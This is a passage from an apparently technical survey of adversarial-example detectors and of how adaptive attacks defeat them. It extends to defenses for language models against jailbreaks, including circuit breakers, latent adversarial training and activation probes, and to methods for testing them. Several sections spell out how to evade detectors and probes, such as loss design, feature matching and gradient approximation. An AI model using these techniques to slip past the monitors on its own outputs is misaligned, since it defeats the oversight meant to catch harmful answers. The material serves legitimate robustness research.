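An independent comparison of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), also found squeezing effective on MNIST and medium to poor elsewhere. On photographs of house numbers, squeezing caught 47.5% of the images made with a weak version of the fast gradient sign method, with 5.1% false positives. Researchers still use squeezing as a baseline, though often in a reduced form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its own method with a version that uses only the median filter and has a 20% false-positive rate. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered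 Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its score compares how correct the answers are before and after squeezing, so computing it requires the right answers, which a defender wouldn't have in practice.

### An attack that allows for the squeezers

Xu, Evans and Qi described an earlier detector that used a single median filter in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017). They did not consider attackers who adapt to the defense, and said that adapting appeared "non-trivial". They suggested that squeezing did so well against Carlini and Wagner's attacks because those attacks change the image as little as possible, which makes the changes easy to undo.

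Warren He and colleagues tested feature squeezing against an attacker who knows about it. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to each squeezer separately, counting any wrong class as a success. Rounding is hard to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero. They therefore ran the search on the classifier without rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded version of the current image also fooled it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

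Smoothing needed no such workaround, because they could put the median filter inside the model and compute gradients through it. To evade the whole detector, they ran the search on the original and smoothed versions together and kept only images whose score, with rounding included, was below 0.3076, the MNIST threshold in an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' work.

They succeeded on every image. The average L2 distortion was:

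| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit; 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter alone (3×3; 2×2) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding and 2×2 median filter, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter alone did not increase the distortion, and a larger five-by-five-pixel window reduced it to 0.612 on MNIST. The full detector raised the distortion about 3.4 times on MNIST and 2.8 times on CIFAR-10. He et al. still call the changes very small and conclude that the combination is at best marginally stronger than rounding alone.

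In the CIFAR-10 column, the full detector took less distortion to beat than rounding alone, although it should be harder to beat. An image with a score below 0.3076 gets nearly the same probabilities before and after rounding, so if the original fools the classifier, the rounded version almost always will too. The nearest image that beats rounding should therefore be about as close as the nearest one that beats the full detector, or closer. The search that produced the 0.945 figure for rounding must have missed much nearer examples. The other figures for defended classifiers are also upper bounds, and probably looser than those for undefended classifiers, because researchers had spent more time refining attacks on the undefended ones.

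### A stricter threshold and a random one

For their final version, Xu and colleagues used a different MNIST classifier and cut the threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029. They reran He and colleagues' attack with code from He's team, changing only the attack's target threshold. The attack now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, 44% when the target was the next class in the list, and 24% when it was the class the classifier rated least likely. Each image took about 20 seconds, about 60 times longer than the ordinary L2 attack. That is still not long in absolute terms, since Carlini and Wagner's L∞ and L0 attacks took 50 seconds or more per MNIST image in Xu and colleagues' timings.

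They objected mainly to counting an attack as successful no matter how much it distorted the image. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can always force a wrong answer, often by making the image unrecognizable to a person. When they clipped the changes so that no pixel moved by more than 0.3, the attack succeeded on 1% of images when any wrong class counted, and on none for the two targeted goals.

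Xu and colleagues also tried making the rounding unpredictable by drawing the cutoff between black and white from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. With no limit on distortion, the attacks' success rates fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16.2% and 7.6%. An attacker can adapt by looking for an image that works at several cutoffs. When they required success at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the rates rose to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. Distortion also rose, from an average L2 of 2.80 to 3.63 for the untargeted attack, and many of the images looked suspicious or unrecognizable.

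The defender can legitimately keep the random cutoff secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts randomness drawn afresh for each input, provided the attacker knows the distribution. The attack on three cutoffs is therefore the fairer test, and a search over more cutoffs might do better still. For the least likely class, the attack on the randomized detector reached 28.5%, slightly better than the 24% the original attack reached on the fixed one. With 100 images the difference could be chance, but the original figure could also have been low more because the search was weak than because the detector was strong.

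Xu and colleagues hoped that detection would also expose attackers who were still searching for a working adversarial example, since even their failed attempts might be flagged. The detector flagged between 20% and 25% of failed adversarial examples, well above the rate for ordinary images. This could help against attackers who must test every attempt on the live system, but those with a copy of the classifier and the squeezers can search offline and submit only what works.

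### Beating the detector without modelling it

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues' final version. They only increased the strength of existing attacks and did not include the squeezers in their search.

In Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the strength setting is $\kappa$, the minimum lead the wrong class's logit must have. Raising $\kappa$ had already helped adversarial examples transfer to distilled networks, and it also helps them evade the squeezing detector. As a rough illustration, suppose squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead by 30. An image with a lead of 10 returns to the right class, so the predictions before and after squeezing disagree completely and the score is close to 2. An image with a lead of 40 keeps a lead of 10. With two classes, the right class's probability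 then rises from practically zero to about 0.000045, and the score is about 0.00009, far below even the strict threshold of 0.0029.

When untargeted (any wrong class allowed), this attack evaded the MNIST detector on none of the images at $\kappa = 10$, the value Xu and colleagues had used. Its success rate rose to 15% at $\kappa = 20$, 64% at 30 and 87% at 40, while the average L2 distortion rose from 1.96 to 3.59. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack succeeded on 32% of images at $\kappa = 10$, 96% at 50 and 100% at 70. When it targeted the next class instead, its success rate at $\kappa = 10$ was 0%. The attack and its strength were the same in both cases, so this difference supports the idea that the detector is weaker against untargeted attacks.

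Sharma and Chen did better with an attack called EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's formula. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and penalizing it favours larger changes to fewer pixels. They also ran the basic iterative method with ever larger limits on the change per pixel. Their untargeted results on MNIST can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Attack on the MNIST detector, any wrong class | Success | Average L2 | Average L∞ |
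|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' attack, rerun by Xu and colleagues | 68% | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| Xu and colleagues' attack on the random cutoff | 46.5% | 3.63 | 0.89 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |

At $\kappa = 20$, EAD succeeded more often than the rerun of He and colleagues' attack at about the same L2 distortion, even though EAD uses no information about the squeezers. The comparison is inexact because the two teams used different samples of 100 images, and Sharma and Chen's average distortions seem to include images that the detector caught, since they report distortions even for settings at which no image escaped detection. Still, the results make it hard to treat 68% as a measure of the detector's strength. Xu and colleagues had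 kept the attack settings that He and colleagues chose for another classifier and a looser threshold, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks often fail on a new defense until someone retunes them.

### What the cap of 0.3 shows

Xu and colleagues' procedure doesn't support their most impressive figure, the failure rate under the cap. The attack by He and colleagues minimizes L2 distortion, so it can change some pixels a lot, and in its successful images the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 or more. Xu and colleagues clipped these changes to 0.3. If the attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.8, the pixel rounds to white. Clipping lowers it to 0.3, which rounds to black again. The clipped image fails because clipping has undone the attack, which would happen even if other adversarial examples existed within the limit.

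A proper test would search within the limit from the start. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2 and projected gradient descent for L∞, and then adapting the attack to the defense. Neither side in this exchange ran an L∞ attack that accounted for the squeezers.

Even so, the detector may well resist most attacks on MNIST that change each pixel by at most 0.3, more because of the images than the detector. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of up to 0.3 can move only that 6%, about 47 of 784 pixels, across the cutoff. The paper reports that a standard network with one-bit inputs had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative white-box attack with this limit, roughly the same as the adversarially trained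 model of the time. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) makes the same comparison and describes the leading MNIST defense as not much better than turning the image black and white.

A theoretical result in Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, supports the same conclusion. The paper proves that, ignoring computing time, a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. The classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of its input for an image that the detector accepts, then returns that image's class. The unaltered original lies in that region, so the search has at least one image to find. Any other image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so a robust detector accepts it only if its class is right. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published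 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. A claim of robustness at 0.3 on MNIST is more plausible by this test, since it implies a classifier robust at 0.15, and adversarial training had already produced one robust at 0.3.

A tester could settle the matter for a given image by searching the 47 or so pixels that can cross the cutoff for a combination that changes the classifier's answer on the rounded copy. The tester would then adjust the remaining pixels until the classifier gave the same wrong answer for the original and smoothed versions.

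A good result would still be weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes rotating each digit by 20 degrees before running the L∞ attack, which cut the one-bit network's accuracy to 65%. Also flipping five random pixels took it below 50%. The one-bit network can also fail to respond to changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered so that people read them as a different number, although no pixel crosses the cutoff. The network receives the same black-and-white picture as before, so it gives the old, now incorrect answer with high confidence.

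### Whether large changes count as a break

Xu and colleagues are right that a success rate means little if the attacker may change the input by any amount. Carlini and colleagues later likewise advised reporting distortion instead of success rate when an attack has no distortion limit. But He and colleagues did report distortion, and they based their conclusion mainly on it.

The limit of 0.3 also came late. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must respect the limits a defense sets for itself, but Xu and colleagues set no numerical limit for their detector. Six of the ten static attacks in their MNIST tests made changes with an average L∞ between 0.656 and 1. Xu and colleagues counted those images as adversarial examples when the detector caught them, and the figure of 98.15% depends on them, so it is inconsistent to rule out changes of the same size when the detector misses them.

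There is a better argument for their choice of norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) favours L∞ for object recognition and discourages L2. In its example, an image with uniform noise added is still easy to recognize, but it is further from the original in L2 than many images of a different class. A small L2 distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would still see the same digit. L∞ has the opposite fault, because a single stray white pixel gives a distance of 1 without causing anyone to misread the digit.

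Turning one pixel from black to white adds 1 to the squared L2 distance, so EAD's average L2 distortion of 2.77 at $\kappa = 20$ is equivalent to fully inverting about eight pixels, and He and colleagues' 4.76 to inverting about 23. Fooling an undefended classifier took about two. EAD's average is below the 2.87 for the static L2 attack aimed at the next class, which Xu and colleagues accepted as producing adversarial examples. By that standard, EAD breaks the defense, and its L∞ distortion of 0.92 doesn't justify dismissing the result.

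The basic iterative method, by contrast, can alter every pixel. An L∞ limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey, so a limit of 0.9 hardly constrains the attack. Its average L2 distortion equals that of inverting more than 100 pixels, and Sharma and Chen say these images are clearly distorted, so its 100% success rate shouldn't count. The attacks aimed at the least likely class fall in between, with L2 distortions of 4.8 to 5.7 at the settings that succeeded more than 90% of the time. All three teams used sample images to support their case, but none reports asking other people to identify the digits.

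### The unanswered attack on photographs

The reply to He and colleagues covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues didn't rerun the attack on CIFAR-10 because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code. The argument from a stricter threshold doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 either, because He and colleagues kept their adversarial images below a score of 0.3076, and the final detector's threshold is 1.1402, almost four times as high. The final detector adds the non-local filter and uses a different classifier, so it might catch some of the old images. But those images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered photographs, so a threshold low enough to catch them would probably also reject a large share of unaltered images.

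Rounding also protects photographs much less. The five-bit version in the CIFAR-10 detector reliably absorbs changes only when a pixel starts near the middle of its level, and then only changes of up to about 0.016, or four brightness steps. That is half the change that researchers now usually allow an attacker. When any wrong class counted as success, Sharma and Chen's iterative attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with an L∞ distortion of 0.07, about 18 brightness steps. They found little visible distortion in such images. The same attack needed 0.3 when the target class was chosen in advance.

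The loose threshold may make the detector easier to evade. Suppose an attacker stops as soon as the wrong class is as probable as the right one, so that dog and cat each have a probability of 0.5. If squeezing restores complete certainty that the picture shows a cat, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The detector with the single median filter had a CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.7423 and would have flagged this image, but it had 20% false positives. The final detector would miss it. Xu and colleagues tested only confident adversarial examples because, they argued, a defender could easily reject low-confidence predictions. Their detector has no such rule, and adding one would also reject more ordinary photographs, especially on ImageNet, where their classifier's average confidence is only 75%.

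## Defenses that read or reshape a model's internal features

The squeezing detector compares only a classifier's outputs, but other defenses use its internal features, the numbers computed in its hidden layers. Two photographs of cats may have few pixel values in common and still produce similar numbers in the last hidden layer, because training leads the network to treat them alike. If an attacker alters a cat picture until the network classifies it as a dog, those numbers have to change, and they may end up in a region where neither cats nor dogs normally fall. Some defenses therefore look for unusual features. Others, mostly for language models, retrain the model so that its features are less useful to an attacker.

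### Detectors on hidden layers

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) check whether an image's features are close to those of training images in the same class. When the network labels an image a dog, their detector compares its features in the last hidden layer with those of every dog in the training set. Each training dog adds a number close to 1 if its features are near the image's, and close to 0 if they are far away. The total estimates the density of training dogs around the image in feature space, and a low total suggests that the image isn't much like a real dog.

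They saw that this would miss an adversarial image whose features landed very close to those of real dogs, so they added another measure. They run the network 50 times, each time switching off a random selection of hidden units (dropout), and record how much the outputs vary. A simple classifier then combines the two measures. Given one adversarial image and one ordinary or randomly noisy image, the combined detector ranked the adversarial one as more suspicious 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing. One measure sometimes caught what the other missed. When the basic iterative method pushed CIFAR-10 images well past the point of misclassification, only 4% of them produced more varied outputs than the originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

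In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) train a small neural network to detect adversarial images from a classifier's internal features. They train the classifier and freeze it, make an adversarial copy of every training image, and train the detector with cross-entropy loss to tell the copies from the originals. The detector takes its input from one of the classifier's hidden layers, and a middle layer worked best for most attacks. They tested it on equal numbers of original and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. For every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector judged more than 80% of the images correctly. A detector trained on the basic iterative method also caught the weaker fast gradient sign method, but one trained on the fast gradient sign method did not catch the basic iterative method.

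Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and follows a mixture of two slopes, one that makes the classifier wrong and one that makes the detector less likely to flag the image. With the right mixture, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then retrained the detector on images from this attack, generating new ones throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every mixture they tried. But the attack in this test could change each colour value by only one brightness step out of 255. Metzen and colleagues also suggest that retraining may leave the detector with irregular blind spots that are hard to find by following slopes. Any part of the gain that comes from these blind spots being hard to find is gradient masking.

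Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features are from the nearest class average. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$ in some layer, and $\mu_c$ the average features of the training images in class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The distance is

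$$d(x) = \min_c \; (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two vary independently. An image 5 units from the cat average in the first feature scores $5^2/1^2 = 25$, while an image 5 units away in the second scores $5^2/10^2 = 0.25$. The straight-line distance is the same for both images, and Lee and colleagues found that measure much less effective.

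The detector calculates the distance at every layer and combines the results in a weighted average. With a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it caught 95.8% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. Weights tuned on the fast gradient sign method alone also worked against more complex attacks. All these results come from attackers who did not adapt to the detector.

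### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* how misleading such figures can be. They tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the three that Feinman, Metzen and their colleagues proposed.

Carlini and Wagner began with a static attacker, who ran their L2 attack on the classifier alone. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed. Their copy of the Metzen detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% from this one, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector checked several hidden layers in turn for unusual statistics and rejected an image if any layer failed the check. It rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

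The density measure worked on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with 92% of their images from a Carlini and Wagner attack showing a lower density. But they used the L0 version of the attack, which gave their images an average L2 distortion of 2.70, while the L2 version could fool an undefended network with a distortion of about 0.17. The networks also differed, but a change 16 times as large is much more likely to make an image's features look odd.

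A detector that analysed pixel statistics could tell adversarial MNIST digits from real ones, but only because of a quirk of the data. The pixels around the border of a real MNIST image are nearly always exactly zero, and attacks had been changing them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and real images.

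They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. For the detectors that are themselves neural networks, they treated classifier and detector as one network with an extra class, "adversarial". If the classifier's logits are $z_i$ and the detector's output $D(x)$ is positive for a suspicious image, the extra class gets the logit

$$(D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i z_i$$

Suppose the largest logit is 5, for dog. If $D$ is 0.2, the extra class has a logit of 6, so the combined network outputs the extra class. If $D$ is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of 4, so the network outputs dog. An attacker can therefore run the ordinary L2 attack on the combined network with "dog" as the target. If the attack succeeds, the classifier labels the image a dog and the detector accepts it.

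With this attack, and others designed for the remaining detectors, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. Their main results for the detectors discussed here, and for a detector network that reads pixels instead of hidden layers, were:

| Detector | Images | Static attack caught | Average L2, without → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading pixels | CIFAR-10 | 70% (40% false positives) | under 5% more |
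| Network reading hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% (28% false positives) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density in last hidden layer | MNIST | effective, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 5 times more, to 1.1 |

The detector networks added the least protection. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, since an attack that can fool one neural network can presumably fool two. They trained the hidden-layer detector in the ordinary way, so the result doesn't cover the version Metzen and colleagues hardened. Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little, because an attacker who knew the classifier could train a separate copy of the detector on different data and use it to fool the real one 84% of the time, or 98% of the time with 28% more distortion.

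Dropout held up best. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it, which used the extra class. That attack failed because the measure of how much the answers vary depends on probabilities, which differ so much in size that no single value of the attack's constant $c$ could balance the measure against distortion. They then made several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that every copy put in the target class. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

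They call dropout the only defense of the ten that wasn't completely broken, because the attacker had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much. They still judged those changes imperceptible. The L2 distortion was 1.1, which is about five brightness steps per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values. On MNIST, the distortions for dropout and density were nearly large enough for people to notice.

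### Why joined detectors fail together

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues tested whether combining detectors that each miss some attacks would catch nearly all of them. They used the network reading pixels, the network reading hidden layers and the density measure, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attacker used the extra-class method again, with $D$ set at each step to the highest of the three detectors' outputs. The average distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, and the changes stayed imperceptible. Combining the three probably helped a little more than using the hidden-layer network alone, which had raised distortion by 34% in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but the starting distortions differ too much for an exact comparison.

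He and colleagues also attacked a group of classifiers designed to work together, in which one handles all the classes and the others specialize in subsets of them. They fooled it on every MNIST image they tried, with an average distortion of 2.50, which they describe as 81% more than for a single classifier. That comparison seems generous to the defense, because the 81% matches a baseline of 1.38, their figure for untargeted attacks, while the attack on the group was targeted. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on undefended MNIST networks needed distortions of 1.76 to 2.05.

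Multiplying the detectors' miss rates would give a far more hopeful prediction. Against the static attack on CIFAR-10, the pixel network missed 30% of adversarial images and the hidden-layer network missed 19%. If they failed independently, only $0.30 \times 0.19 = 0.057$, or 5.7%, would get past both. He and colleagues built adversarial images against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

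| Images built to fool | Also fool the pixel network | Also fool the hidden-layer network | Also fool the density measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density measure | 21% | 18% | – |

Of the images built to fool the hidden-layer network, 51% also fooled the pixel network, about nine times the predicted share. Part of the error comes from including the hidden-layer network's 19% miss rate in the prediction, because that rate applies to an attacker who ignores that network. Once an image has fooled the hidden-layer network, it only has to fool the pixel network, which would happen 30% of the time if the two failed independently. The rest of the gap, from 30% to 51%, suggests that an image that fools one network is more likely than usual to fool the other. This split is rough because the miss rates and the transfer rates come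 from different experiments.

At least 43% of these images must get past all three detectors. The pixel network stops 49% of them and the density measure stops 8%, so together those two can stop at most 57%. The density measure barely works on CIFAR-10, which partly explains why so many images fool it. But these images were designed to fool only one detector, and an attacker who includes all three in the search does better.

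Combining detectors also increases false alarms. The detectors with miss rates of 30% and 19% had false-positive rates of 40% and 28%, respectively. A system that rejected any image flagged by either detector would reject between 40% and 68% of ordinary images, depending on how much their false positives overlap.

### Rerouting a language model's features

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every layer computes a set of features for each token. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, bypass the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves the features behind harmful answers intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use them. Their method, representation rerouting, retrains the model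 to disrupt those features. They call the result a circuit breaker because the model should become incoherent once it starts a harmful answer, whatever attack made it start.

The training uses a circuit-breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of ordinary conversations whose features should stay the same. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, Zou and colleagues remove the requests from the circuit-breaker set and keep only the harmful answers, because otherwise the model's features would reflect its refusal instead of the harmful content. They also add examples of refusals to the retain set so that the model keeps its ability to refuse.

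They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train small added weights in a second copy. Both copies process the same text, and the training compares their features, $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$. On harmful text the loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{old}}}{\|r_{\text{new}}\| \, \|r_{\text{old}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old features are (3, 4), new features of (4, 3) give a loss of 0.96, and (4, −3) give a loss of 0. Because of the maximum, training stops pushing the features apart once they reach a right angle. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the features towards a random direction, but found the right-angle version gave the best balance between robustness and ability.

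On text from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the old and new features:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\|_2$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. The weight starts entirely on the rerouting loss and shifts gradually until both count equally.

Zou and colleagues tested the method with nine kinds of attack and one run without an attack. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on the open model Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. An adversarially trained version of Mistral averaged 31.7%. It did better than rerouting on the attack used in its training (7.8% against 11.2%) but much worse on most of the others, which supports the claim that rerouting depends less on anticipating particular attacks. However, Zou and colleagues chose their training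 settings using ready-made attack prompts from the same benchmark's validation set, so the test wasn't entirely independent of the training.

They also argue that defenders have an advantage in text generation that they lack in image classification. An attacker has to keep control through many steps, and the defender can interrupt the answer at any of them. If an attack had an independent 99% chance of surviving each token, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tokens. But the independence assumption is again doubtful, because an attack that has survived 50 tokens has probably put the model in a state where the next 50 will be easier. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine how much protection the defender gains.

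### Latent adversarial training and probes

Latent adversarial training adapts ordinary adversarial training to internal features. Instead of altering the prompt, the trainer adds a small change $\delta$ to the features in a chosen hidden layer, and searches for the change that does most damage. The trainer then adjusts the model so that it still gives the right answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta), \, y\big)$$

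Here $h_\theta$ is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the desired answer. For safety training, the data can pair harmful requests with refusals, so the loss is high when the altered features make a refusal unlikely. The trainer mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

Any jailbreak, however it is worded, has to act through the model's features, so training against changes to the features may cover prompts that nobody has written yet. Searching for attacks is also easier in the features, because they can change by any small amount, while a prompt changes only by whole tokens. The main difficulty is choosing $\epsilon$, the limit on the size of the changes used in training. If it is too small, real jailbreaks may shift the features further than the training did. If it is too large,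 the model may lose ability while learning to resist changes that no prompt can cause.

An activation probe only reads the features, as the detectors of 2017 did. Engineers run a frozen model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, record the features $h$ from one or more layers, and train a small classifier on them, usually with cross-entropy loss. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

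where $p$ is the estimated probability that the text is harmful, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a layer with 4,096 features, that is only 4,097 numbers, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. When the probability passes a threshold, the system can stop the answer or send it for closer checking.

Probes are usually trained much as Metzen and colleagues trained their detector, and they have a similar weakness. If the training texts contain no jailbreaks, or only crude ones, the probe may miss better ones. Attacking a probe may be harder, though. Metzen and colleagues point out that an operator has to show users the model's output but can keep the detector's verdict private. The attacker who fooled their detector through a separate copy still had access to the real classifier, while a user of a commercial language model would need substitutes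 for both the model and the probe.

Independent testers have since got past defenses of this kind. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) concluded that the robustness claimed for circuit breakers may be overestimated, but added that the result may not carry over directly to the attackers language models usually face. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke JBShield, another defense that works on a language model's internal features.

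*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a replacement detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues had used for images. It measures how far a prompt's features are from those of a reference collection and rejects prompts that are too far away. Harmless requests and undisguised harmful ones both count as legitimate, so it looks for signs of a jailbreak and presumably leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusal training. The features vary by different amounts and are strongly correlated across layers, which makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate, so the paper uses a standard correction that makes the matrix safe to invert.

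The paper reports that this detector works well against several types of jailbreak. The idea for the detector came from a set of adversarial prompts whose distances were clearly separate from those of legitimate prompts. Those prompts existed before the detector did, so their separation doesn't show how well the detector would catch prompts written to keep the distance small.

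## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

To find out how well a jailbreak detector works, testers need prompts written to get past it. Every defense needs this kind of test, and researchers developed most of the method on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues collected it in a 2019 guide, which gives advice but reports no experiments of its own. They warn readers not to follow its checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item, while some of the strongest defenses of the time did not pass them all.

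### What would count as a break

The tester first writes down what the attacker wants, knows and may change, which is called the threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy under attack when the attacker has full access and changes no pixel by more than 0.031, or about eight brightness steps.

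Evaluations usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works and lacks at most a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and the attacker can't work it out by sending queries. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

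Athalye and colleagues object to limiting the attacker's computation, for example to a few hundred steps. They write that robustness hasn't increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right if robustness means that no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size. The extra time may still matter to someone judging a partial defense, but it should be measured separately from robustness.

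### Why the existing attacks fail

The tester then runs existing attacks on the defense and, when they fail, looks for the reason. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They read each paper and its source code, guessed where the defense might be weak, and tested their guesses. They began with plain gradient descent and made the attack more complicated only when that failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed. They found that many elaborate defenses had only one or two parts that mattered.

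An attack may also fail because the attack itself is faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the defensive parts of the system and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, something other than the defense is stopping it. They also suggest trying any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, because it is easy to invent an attack that doesn't work on anything.

### A loss that covers the whole system

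A gradient attack changes an input to raise or lower some number, and choosing that number is the main task in designing an adaptive attack. The number should account for every part of the defense, including any preprocessing and any detector. It should also be consistent, meaning that a better value always makes a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found many evaluations that did not meet this requirement.

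Suppose an attacker wants a cat picture to pass as a dog. Let $a$ be the dog logit minus the largest other logit, and $b$ the margin by which the detector accepts the image. The attack succeeds only if both are positive. Maximizing $a + b$ ranks an image with $a = 10$ and $b = -2$, which the detector rejects, above one with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, which succeeds, so even a perfect search would return the wrong image. Maximizing the smaller of $a$ and $b$ solves the problem, because the rejected image then scores −2 and the successful one scores 1.

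The extra-class attack that Carlini and Wagner used on detectors has a consistent loss in this sense. But a consistent loss can still be hard to optimize, as they found in their first attempt on the dropout detector.

For defenses that read internal features, Tramèr and colleagues recommend a different goal, which doesn't require the attacker to model the detector. The attacker picks a real photograph of a dog and alters a picture of a cat until its features in some hidden layer match the dog's. If the match is close enough, everything the network computes after that layer will also be close, so the classifier labels the picture a dog and a detector reading those later layers finds little unusual.

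### Steps with no usable slope

Some defenses contain a step that gives the attacker no slope to follow. Rounding, which feature squeezing uses, is the simplest example. Athalye and colleagues deal with this by running the defense exactly as it is to get the network's answer, but pretending that the awkward step did nothing when they work out the slope. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, they use

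$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

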